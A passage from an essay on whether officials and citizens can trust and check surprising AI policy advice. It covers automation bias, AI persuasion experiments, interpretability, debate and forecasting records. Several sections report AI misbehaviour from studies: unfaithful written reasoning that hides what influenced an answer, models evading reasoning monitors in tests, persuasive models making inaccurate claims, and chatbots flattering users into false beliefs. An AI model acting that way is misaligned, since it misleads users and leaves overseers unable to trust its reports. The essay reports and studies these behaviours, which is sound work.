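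These are rules, and it is harder to find out how officials actually use AI. eolas Magazine describes an Irish department that encourages staff to use Microsoft's Copilot Chat to find information, answer questions and generate ideas, but doesn't record exactly what they use it for. Ministers seem to want officials to use AI more. An Irish cabinet committee was due to discuss a paper on AI in public service reform in November 2026, according to The Irish Times' *AI should be catalyst to rethink how Government operates, Ministers told* (2026). The United Arab Emirates has gone further and plans to have AI help write new laws and amend existing ones, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence to be used in drafting Government department documents* (2025).

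Governments also use AI to process documents. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, describes a government tool called Redbox that lets officials upload their own documents for a language model to draw on. The UK also used AI to help analyze submissions to its Strategic Defence Review. Army Technology's *AI used in UK defence review stays unnamed* reports that the government refused to name the program, so people who sent in evidence couldn't find out which one was used.

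Summarizing sounds like clerical work, but it can affect a decision. Two Cambridge researchers, Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle, looked for the main themes in 63 United Nations documents about AI in four different ways. Leam (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, describes the results:

- Five human experts caught relationships and assumptions that the texts left implicit, which the models missed.
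- A statistical model that finds words occurring together produced 14 rough topics at very little cost, with no quotations to support them.
- A customized version of GPT-4, working from a written protocol, produced 713 labels, each with a quotation that an analyst could check. The researchers built 12 themes from these.
- A script that sent each document to a GPT model produced 473 labels and 57 overlapping themes, which took two more passes to reduce to nine.

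The fourth method was supposed to be fully automated, but the researchers had to write the criteria for merging 57 themes into nine, and whoever writes those criteria decides what counts as a separate theme. They used a 2024 model. A newer one would probably miss less and handle long documents better, but someone would still have to decide when two themes are the same.

AI can influence policy without giving officials advice that contradicts their judgment. Suppose a city asks residents whether to close a housing program, and a model summarizing the answers puts "I would lose my neighbors" under the theme "housing availability." The council reads the summary and concludes that building homes elsewhere would satisfy everyone. The council has no contrary advice to resist, so this influence doesn't depend on whether officials tend to trust AI recommendations.

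Examples of AI forecasting or recommending are much harder to find. In the nearest Irish case, the housing department worked with Microsoft and the consulting firm EY to test Copilot on data reporting for the national housing plan. The Irish Examiner's *Government criticised for not doing more to roll out AI* quotes the department as saying that the tool was not operational but could eventually inform housing policy. None of these cases involves an AI system recommending a policy that officials found counterintuitive and then adopted.

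The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that officials haven't followed AI advice over their own judgment. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Harder better faster stronger will AI improve public policymaking* notes that nobody has a systematic picture of where the public sector uses AI tools, even in central government, or of whether they improve outcomes. An official who asked a chatbot for ideas and liked a surprising one could put it in a policy paper with no record of where it came from.

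AI advice should also be compared with how people actually make policy. Laura Gilbert (2026), in *How AI can transform policymaking*, recalls watching, more than once, "four blokes from the same school" make policy overnight in Downing Street over pizza and beer. She also describes a £3.7 billion reform that split up the probation service in 2014 and paid private companies based on results. The government skipped a pilot and overrode probation staff's objections. A parliamentary committee warned in 2016 that the payment model couldn't work. Slightly fewer offenders reoffended, but those who did committed 22 percent more offenses each, and ending the contracts early cost another £467 million.

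Ministers heard objections from people who knew the system and went ahead anyway. If the same objections had come from an AI, ministers might have ignored them too.

### When the machine disagrees

Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice in favor of one's own judgment despite evidence that the machine is more reliable. Automation bias, the opposite mistake, includes errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, where they act on bad advice. An official who followed a bad counterintuitive recommendation would make an error of commission, while an official with algorithm aversion would reject even a good recommendation.

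By the early 2020s, researchers had found many cases of people following algorithmic advice and many of people departing from it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), a review of that research, reports that police followed incorrect algorithmic advice even when their job was to oversee the algorithm and they were free to ignore it. American judges regularly departed from algorithmic advice, but usually made worse decisions as a result. The review concludes that advice can improve people's predictions overall, although people are typically wrong about when to depart from it.

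*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites earlier findings that complex tasks and time pressure increase over-reliance, while having to answer to other people reduces it. An overnight meeting in Downing Street involves both a complex task and time pressure. Its participants have to answer to other people only if someone will later ask where their idea came from, which is difficult if the government keeps no record of AI use.

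Newer work suggests that some groups are better than others at rejecting wrong advice from an algorithm. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. Each cadet identified a military target in a hypothetical scenario, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, of similar age and education, who had done the same experiment earlier. On easy tasks, the cadets followed the algorithm's wrong advice 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for the public.

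This is close to a direct test of what people do when an AI system contradicts a judgment that was probably sound. Most people stuck with their judgment, and the cadets did so more often than the public. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training in technology and high-stakes decisions may explain the difference, but they acknowledge they can't prove it. The academy selects its students, and fewer than half of those invited took part. The public's answers are also older. They come from a survey that *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) had already reported, and people had used AI much more by 2025.

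A target also has a correct identity, which people can see for themselves when the task is easy. An official who hears that closing a housing program will help the poor can't check the claim by looking again. If people follow wrong advice 18 percent of the time when the right answer is fairly clear, they may follow it more often when it isn't. But they may also ignore it more often, because they can't see any evidence for it either.

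People can reject a machine's advice with terrible results. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own incorrect judgment instead.

A better AI system won't necessarily solve the opposite problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently very accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose a system gives bad advice in ten cases out of 100 and an official catches seven, so three get through. The city then buys a system that gives bad advice in only five cases, but the official has seldom seen it fail and catches just one, so four get through. Lange sensibly wants a system to have a long record of accuracy before people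 defer to it, but the same record may lead them to stop looking for the exceptions in his rule.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, and that its size varies with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. A percentage measured in target identification or medicine therefore may not hold in a ministry.

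The remedy for aversion also depends on its cause. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, distinguishes people who think algorithms are less able from people who dislike choosing them. A record of accurate housing forecasts could persuade the first group but would give the second little reason to change. Some in the second group may be right to object, if they dislike a machine influencing who gets a home.

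### Following advice that fits

People may also follow advice mainly when it agrees with what they already believe, which researchers call selective adherence. In the early 2020s, researchers in the Netherlands tested this by giving people a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that contradicted it. People didn't follow the algorithm more than the expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. But they were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

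The researchers later repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants, soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm for childcare benefits, and did not find selective adherence. The scandal may have made the civil servants more careful. The experimental evidence of selective adherence is weaker for officials than for other people, and it concerns stereotypes about individuals. People might hold a policy belief, such as that cheap housing helps the poor, more or less firmly than a stereotype.

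The reception of *Urban Dynamics* is less rigorous evidence but more relevant. Many readers seem to have judged the book by whether they liked its conclusions, and if officials judge AI advice the same way, they will ignore most of the advice that surprises them.

However, a claim that surprises the public may not surprise the minister. Gilbert says that policy sometimes comes from a minister or adviser who already holds a confident view. For example, a minister might have always thought that housing programs trap people in poverty. If an AI system forecast that closing one would help its residents, the minister might quote the forecast in every interview. Voters would see a counterintuitive result from an impressive machine, even though it confirmed what the minister already believed. If the forecast had gone the other way, the public might never have heard about it.

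Selective adherence could therefore help a counterintuitive policy get adopted if the minister in charge is one of the few people who expected the predicted result. To judge how much the forecast should change their beliefs, citizens would have to ask how many forecasts the minister requested, just as they would ask a modeler how many settings he or she tried.

### Changing minds in nine minutes

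Older studies of advice usually gave people a prediction or a score, but a chatbot can also argue for its advice. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with statements about a political issue on a 100-point scale before and after talking to one of 19 language models. The researchers had told each model which position to argue for. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted an average of seven turns and nine minutes.

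On average, participants moved 9.4 points further toward the model's side than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions.

| | Average condition | Maximum persuasion (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Shift among people who disagreed at first | 15.2 points | 26.5 points |
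| Factual claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of those claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

The second row is the most relevant to counterintuitive claims because it covers people who disagreed with the model. They moved further than everyone else, partly because they started further from its position. A month after the first experiment, between 36 and 42 percent of the original shift remained among people who had talked to GPT-4o. If the same share of a 26.5-point shift lasted, about 10 points would remain.

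Models persuaded people mainly by giving them more information. Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the participant's moral values, and telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. Making models larger helped a little, and training them to persuade helped more. This training let a small open model that runs on a laptop match a much larger commercial one, so a campaign group or a city's housing department could afford to do it.

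The AI's claims tended to be less accurate when it was more persuasive. When researchers told the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to use information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The figures in the table imply about one inaccurate claim in an average conversation and between six and seven in a maximally persuasive one.

The falsehoods don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims had no extra effect once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. A model that argues by listing many facts apparently starts to run out of true ones, but an honest persuader could probably do about as well. Listeners can't tell an honest persuader from a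 dishonest one without checking the claims, and nine minutes is too short to check 22 of them.

These results don't show what an AI adviser would do in a ministry. The researchers instructed the models to win an argument, which most advisers aren't supposed to do, and paid the participants to take part. People who talk to a chatbot about politics on their own might stop after one exchange. Many of the statements also mixed factual and moral questions, so we can't tell whether people changed their minds about a policy's effects or about what they value.

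*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reports an experiment on the second possibility. People talked to language models that researchers had given a moral slant. One leaned toward deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even if they have good results, and another toward utilitarianism, which judges acts by their results. The conversations shifted people's moral views, and those shifts went along with changes in their attitudes to policies. For example, people who became more deontological were less willing to support abortion freedom or legal prostitution.

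The researchers inferred this link from a statistical analysis of how the two sets of answers varied together, which is weaker evidence than a direct effect on policy views would be. If they're right, a model could change what people want from housing policy without making any forecasts about housing, so checking its predictions would not reveal a problem.

Voters can also ask a chatbot whom to vote for. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) found that following a language model's recommendations could improve the match between voters and parties, especially for people with little political interest or formal education. But the recommendations had substantial biases, and it was unclear why they differed from those of a model built by experts. The people with the most to gain are presumably also among the least likely to notice a bias. The result concerns the quality of the advice and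 doesn't show how many voters would abandon their usual party at a chatbot's suggestion.

### Agreement in everyday use

Outside of experiments, the more common problem may be that chatbots agree too readily. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't reflect their values. The two lead researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, when they wrote the paper.

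They illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might wrongly convince the person that the forest is scrubland. It might pressure them into thinking that economic needs should come first, although they don't believe that. Or it might draft a public comment that doesn't express their position.

Only about one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort someone's beliefs about reality, and 0.048 percent of all conversations contained signs that such distortion had happened. The second figure is probably too low, because people who come to believe something false don't usually return to tell the chatbot so. Roughly 5 percent of conversations about society and culture had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development.

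Sharma and colleagues found that chatbots most often distorted users' beliefs through flattery, by confirming a belief the user already held, which the user then built on. Chatbots made up claims less often. Users rarely pushed back, and they gave conversations with the potential to distort their beliefs a thumbs-up more often than average. Such conversations became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers couldn't establish why.

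In these conversations, the AI system made people more confident in what they already suspected, which is nearly the reverse of a counterintuitive-policy claim. Someone who believes that newcomers are ruining the neighborhood could get an articulate theory, including feedback loops, of why this is happening, and might then see it as a discovery that other people's intuition had missed. Companies that train chatbots on users' approval have some incentive to reinforce users' beliefs, and much less to provide advice that users find wrong and annoying.

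But these were ordinary consumers using one company's product, and most weren't discussing policy. Officials may behave differently when a colleague will read the result. The researchers also point out that deferring to an AI system isn't harmful in itself, but becomes a problem when people end up with false beliefs or act against their own values.

### Ignored in a report, persuasive in a chat?

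In the persuasion experiments, people who disagreed with a model moved a long way toward its position in a few minutes. This suggests that advice can sway people even when it contradicts their beliefs, so there is reason to worry about the influence of counterintuitive recommendations.

The findings conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. The Dutch participants decided whether to follow a prediction, while Hackenburg's participants marked a point on a scale. Someone whose support for closing a housing program rises from 20 to 35 out of 100 has changed their opinion quite a lot, but would presumably still vote against closing it. Most opponents could therefore remain opposed despite a large average shift. Such a shift could still decide a close vote, since people near the middle need to move only a little to change sides.

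The form of the advice explains some of this too. Talking to a model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message that a model had written. A resident who tells a chatbot that families come to the neighborhood to be near relatives gets an immediate answer to that objection and then to the next one. Forrester thought the hostile official from Harlem had needed about five hours of this kind of discussion. A chatbot can have that discussion with everyone in the city at the same time. But even the written messages moved people by around seven points, so advice can influence people who have no chance to argue with it.

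Officials also have more at stake than survey participants, who can change an answer without explaining it to anyone. A minister who drops a housing program has to face the residents, the party and the people who designed it, and may stick to a position after privately losing confidence in it. This makes officials less likely to change position than survey participants, at least on issues where they have taken a public stand. On the many technical questions where they have no position yet, they have less to defend, and the findings on time pressure and over-reliance seem more relevant.

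So ministers will most likely not act on a surprising AI recommendation that arrives in a report on a subject they care about, unless they already wanted to do what it recommends. Officials are more likely to follow a surprising recommendation if it comes from a chatbot they consult all day, concerns a matter nobody has argued about, and follows a long run of good advice. None of the experiments tested officials in that situation. A government could run such a test by having officials predict the results of finished but unpublished trials, giving them AI forecasts that contradict some of their predictions, and recording when they switch. If some of the forecasts were deliberately wrong, the government would also learn whether officials switch when they should.

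### Following advice and accepting authority

Officials and citizens could follow AI advice without thinking that an AI system should have more say, just as a driver can follow a navigation app without believing it has any right to choose the destination. In *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc treat citizens' trust in algorithmic decisions and their responses to them as a separate research subject from the biases of the officials who use the algorithms.

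In an opinion survey, someone who says they trust AI to decide housing policy may mean that it forecasts accurately, that it would be fairer than the current council, or that it has a right to decide. Only the third meaning supports a claim to authority, and the second may reflect distrust of the council more than trust in the AI. A good survey would separate these meanings by describing the same decision to everyone and varying only who made it: an AI system, a council that followed its advice, or a council that overruled it.

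It should also ask people who lose from the decision, because most people will accept a process that gives them what they want. If residents who would lose their homes still thought the process legitimate, that would be much better evidence, though it wouldn't settle Estlund's question of whether they ought to accept it. If a chatbot had spent nine minutes persuading them first, their acceptance would partly measure how persuasive it was.

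## Can people check a surprising policy recommendation from an AI system?

After nine minutes with a persuasive chatbot, a council member may still not know whether its advice is good. To check, they could inspect the model, read its explanation, verify the result, look up the model's track record, or ask other AI systems. How well each of these works depends heavily on the policy.

### Inspecting the model

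Forrester could print his urban model's equations in a book, and a critic could pick one and explain why it was wrong. A large language model contains no such equations about cities. According to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the model turns words into lists of numbers and passes them through layers of mathematical operations. It learns from texts with the last word missing, and training adjusts the numbers in those operations, called parameters, until the model is good at supplying that word. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. Printed at 5,000 to a page, they would fill 35 million pages, with no labels to show which ones, if any, represent the effect of cheap housing on migration.

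Secrecy is only part of the reason an AI system's recommendation is hard to check. Some companies let anyone download their models' parameters, but a critic still can't identify any single parameter as a mistake about housing.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked one of the company's models for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity that represented Texas, and when they replaced it with the activity for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step. But the method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours to analyze. A policy recommendation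 may rest on much more text, including thousands of words of reasoning and hundreds of documents.

A better version of this method could still give a city reasons to reject a recommendation. It might reveal that advice to close a housing program depended on the minister's known opinion, or that nothing in the model's processing represented families wanting to live near relatives. It is much harder to see how inspection could show that the advice is right. Forrester's critics could read all of his equations, but they still had to look at actual cities to learn whether poor families move for housing.

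### Reading its explanation

An AI system will usually explain its advice, and many systems write out their reasoning before they answer, but these explanations may not describe what produced the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues had their model add 36 and 59, one pathway inside it estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When they asked how the model got 95, its explanation described the standard method of carrying the one. In another test, they gave the model a calculation that was too hard for it, along with an answer they said they had worked out by hand. The model wrote out steps that led to their answer, but it had chosen an intermediate number to make the steps lead there.

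In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model's written reasoning omits something that influenced its answer. They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a particular option. If a model switched to the suggested option, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. In the other cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint.

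Those are 2025 models, and newer ones may be more open about hints. But in 2026, OpenAI found that its Astra models could get around the tools it uses to monitor their written reasoning. This happened mostly in tests where researchers had told the models to evade monitoring, so it doesn't show that they do it in ordinary use. OpenAI still concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the reasoning.

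If an AI system's explanation contains a complete argument that people can check, they don't need to know how the system came up with it, just as a proof is equally good if the mathematician first guessed the result. But policy arguments are rarely complete. They usually depend on a claim such as "the effect on jobs will outweigh the effect on rents," for which the reader has to rely on the system's judgment. Then it matters a lot whether the system based that judgment on evidence about rents or on a remark about what the minister wanted.

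Officials can use Chen's method without access to the model's internals. They can ask for the recommendation several times each with the minister's opinion in the prompt, with the opposite opinion, and with no opinion. If the advice changes to match the opinion, they should ignore it, however good the explanation is. If it doesn't, they have ruled out one bad reason for the advice.

### Verifying the result

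The best case for trusting AI systems that nobody can inspect comes from mathematics, where people have been able to verify extraordinary results quickly.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which take a list of numbers and produce a new list using only addition and multiplication. The mathematician Terence Tao states it in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant can be calculated from the map at each point. If it is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map can be undone in a small region around each point. The conjecture was that another polynomial map can then undo the whole map.

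On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that this was false, in a post that Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* quotes in its title. Alpöge had used the AI model Claude Fable to find a map of three variables that breaks the rule. A skeptic can check it in two steps. Multiply out the determinant and see that all the variables cancel, leaving a constant. Then find two different inputs with the same output, which means nothing can undo the map, because there would be no way to tell which input to go back to. (Squaring has this problem, since 3 and −3 both give 9.)

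A few lines of code are enough to check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* includes them. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the result in Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. Their entry is dated the day of the announcement.

People could check the map without understanding how Fable found it or why it works. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen complain that the AI offered no explanation. They supply a partial one, which accounts for the combinations of variables in the map but not for their coefficients.

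Other results take more work to verify. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some set of yes-or-no choices satisfies a long list of conditions, each involving up to three of the choices. It held that the time needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of choices, n. Aaronson (2026) reported that in October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time grows roughly like exp(n/√log(n)), which is slower than exponential growth. This result needs a proof, because it covers every possible list of conditions and running the algorithm on a few examples can't establish it. The proof came with a version in Lean, another proof-checking program, as Lance Fortnow described on the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Lean checks every step, so people only have to make sure that the statement being proved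 is the one they care about.

A city could also use a proof checker, but it could only confirm what follows from a model's assumptions, which was not the main dispute about *Urban Dynamics*.

It is hard to verify whether a policy worked even after it has been tried, because its effects can take decades to appear and people disagree about what would count as success.

People also can't observe the alternative. A mathematician can put both inputs into the map and compare the outputs, but a city can't both close its program and keep it. Suppose unemployment among the city's poor falls from 12 to 9 percent in the ten years after the program closes, while it falls from 12 to 8 percent in similar cities that kept their programs. Although unemployment fell, closing the program may have left it a percentage point higher than it would otherwise have been, or the other cities may not have been similar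 enough for the comparison.

When results are hard to verify, an AI system's advice is likely to be worse as well as harder to check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. In November 2026 the evaluation nonprofit METR released new tests with similar results. According to a summary of an MIT Technology Review report in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

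The same report gives a plausible reason. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding has come from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and is easiest when a computer can tell which attempts succeeded. Housing policy is harder to train this way, because nobody can let a model close a million housing programs and reward it for the closures that turned out well. So a council shouldn't trust a model on housing policy because it refuted a famous hypothesis, though it would be equally wrong to assume that skill never carries over from one field to another. Some of it may have carried over to forecasting.

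### Track record

In the earlier example, Goldman's astronomer earned the trust of people who knew no astronomy by predicting eclipses. AI systems now have a similar public record, and it has improved very quickly.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by about 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer, which is far too small to distinguish from luck. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. In the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, bots held five of the top ten places on August 20. AFP reported that AI systems finished first and second when the cup ended in September.

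In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) describes a change of mind. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, partly because the models didn't seem able to produce new insights. Their success with open problems in mathematics counted heavily against that view. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but the Metaculus results support the revised view.

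On ForecastBench, a separate comparison, AI systems have probably matched "superforecasters," people with outstanding forecasting records, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the market price. *The copier line*, an analysis posted on a forecasting forum, calculates that 442 of 527 entrants did worse than they would have by copying this price, and that none demonstrably beat it. Markets are hard to beat, so this doesn't make the forecasts bad. But a council that wants to know what closing its housing program will do by 2056 has no market price to start from.

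More importantly, the questions also offer more past cases and faster feedback than the council's. A typical one in the spring round asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. A good forecaster can start from recent deliveries, adjust for the news, and find out in a few weeks whether the adjustment was right. A rare policy with effects over thirty years has few precedents, and its results come too late to improve anyone's method.

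Most forecasting questions are about what will happen, but a city council needs to know what difference its decision will make. Suppose an AI system forecasts 8 percent unemployment if the city closes a program and 10 percent if it keeps it. The city closes the program, unemployment turns out to be 8 percent, and the system's forecast is scored as correct. But if unemployment would have been 7 percent with the program still open, the advice to close it was wrong. Nobody can score the 10 percent forecast, because the city didn't keep the program. A system could therefore have a perfect forecasting record while being wrong about the effect of every policy it recommended.

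Randomized trials measure the difference a policy makes, so Vivalt's finding that language models can forecast trial results is better evidence that a model can advise on policy than a win in the Metaculus Cup. But the trials mostly cover effects over a few months or years.

A track record can also fail to carry over between settings that look alike. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool from the medical software company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate when the company tested it but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Hospitals found this out because patients either develop sepsis or don't, usually within days. A city that relied on a housing model with the same flaw might not find out for decades.

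### Asking other AI systems

If people can't judge an AI system's advice, perhaps another AI system can do it for them, or at least help. The best-developed version of this idea is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It works like this:

1. The council asks whether closing the housing program will help the residents. One AI system has to argue that it will, and another that it won't.
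2. The first argues that closing the program frees land for employers, who will hire the residents.
3. The second attacks the weakest part of this argument, which might be that employers want the land.
4. The first has to defend that point, for example by citing applications for sites nearby.
5. The dispute narrows until it reaches something the council can check for itself, such as whether those applications exist. The council then picks a winner.

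In training, the developers reward whichever system wins the debate. They hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, so that honest arguments tend to win even when the judge knows much less than the debaters.

Debate has helped weaker judges in some experiments. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a story that the judges couldn't read, except for verified quotations. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent without help. For weaker AI models acting as judges, the figures were 76 and 48 percent.

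Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of tasks with AI judges in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. But when the debaters were more capable than the judge and had no extra text, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. A council's situation is often closer to this, because there is no document it hasn't seen that describes the effects of closing the program.

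*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) came closer to real public disputes by testing debate on claims about COVID-19, on which people already had strong opinions. People judged the claims more accurately after hearing two opposing AI advisers than after hearing one, but those who started with mainstream beliefs improved about three times as much as skeptics did. If a counterintuitive policy claim is true, most of the public starts out disbelieving it, and debate may help these people least.

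The method also depends on the last step settling the dispute with a fact, as it does for site applications. A dispute about whether families will keep moving to the city in the 2040s may end with two confident forecasts, and the council would again have to pick the one it found more convincing.

A city could instead ask an AI system to review the recommendation and give a verdict. This requires the reviewer to have good judgment about questions without an agreed answer. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton tested something similar by asking models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. They counted a choice as correct if it matched the one an experienced researcher had confidently preferred. Over 92 pairs, the best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researcher 60 percent of the time. The other models' results were statistically indistinguishable from chance. Baig and colleagues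 estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with the researcher 77 percent of the time.

Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with research. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probability by as much as 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. A reviewer who did the same might approve a housing plan because it addressed every heading in the council's brief.

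The researchers had trouble agreeing too. Before discussing the proposals with a colleague, they agreed with each other only 53 percent of the time. Discussion and the removal of less confident judgments raised this to 68 percent. (The 77 percent comes from pairs where the preferred proposal also scored much higher.) They spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. A reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. That seems right, and it means the models could do better with more help.

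Tests like this are also limited, especially for surprising advice, because they count agreement with experts as success. A model would lose a point for identifying merit in a proposal that every researcher had overlooked.

AI systems do much better when results can settle the question. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on eight AI research problems, and a separate coding agent ran them. The best model, Opus 5.5, reached the best human expert's score with less than half the computing. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, similarly found that the newest models designed better political economy studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to choose better questions. These results suggest that a council should ask an AI reviewer how to test the claim that closing the program will help,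 and give less weight to its opinion on whether the claim is true.

Several AI reviewers, like Goldman's experts, provide better evidence than one only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three AI systems each give a wrong verdict 20 percent of the time, and half of each system's errors come from a shared source, such as a popular but mistaken study in their training data. All three will then be wrong together about 10 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent if their errors were independent. Adding more systems that share this source of error will barely lower the 10 percent figure.

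Shared errors seem to be common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even if different companies had made them. Narayanan similarly worries that research ideas will become more alike because everyone uses the same or similar models. More opinions aren't always better, even when they differ. In the summer comparison at Metaculus, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points per question, while the ten best bots were almost level with them.

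### Experts are opaque too

So far this section has compared AI systems with an ideal adviser whose reasoning anyone can inspect, but no human adviser is like that. Few patients can judge a cardiologist's reasons, and nobody can directly observe whether an economist's forecast came from the data or from a dislike of rent control.

People's explanations are also unreliable. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favored the pair on the far right, but they gave reasons such as the quality of the knit, and nobody mentioned position. Baig and colleagues found a similar order effect in AI models, but models are easier to test because researchers can ask one the same question a thousand times with one detail changed, while a human adviser would soon notice the repetition.

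An AI system can also answer residents' objections for longer than most experts would. This doesn't make its answers correct, but it lets residents find out which assumptions the advice depends on, and they may know something about those assumptions.

More usefully, an AI system can write an explicit simulation. The council could ask it to turn its case for closing the program into a model like Forrester's, with levels, rates and a stated source for every number. The advice would then no longer depend entirely on parameters that nobody can read. HUD's committee never got to run *Urban Dynamics*, but today a tenants' association could have a different AI system run the council's simulation overnight, with every uncertain number doubled and halved, to check whether the recommendation still holds.

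An AI system that supports its advice with a simulation may have reached its conclusion first and built the simulation to fit. This matters less than it would for a verbal explanation, because other people can test the simulation regardless of how it was produced. They would still need evidence for its assumptions, and they should ask how many versions the system tried.

People may even be able to learn new concepts from an AI system. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched its internal workings for concepts that were missing from human games but that another program could learn from examples. They turned these into puzzles for four top grandmasters. The grandmasters first tried some puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions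 and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first ones, though some of AlphaZero's moves went against what they had learned about good chess.

The study had only four players, all among the best in the world. They also had good reason to put in the effort, because AlphaZero's strength was beyond doubt and everyone agrees on what winning at chess means. Still, the study shows that people can learn counterintuitive knowledge from a machine. If an AI system does understand something about cities that planners have missed, planners may be able to learn it too, and then argue about it with reasons of their own.

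### Which policies can people check?

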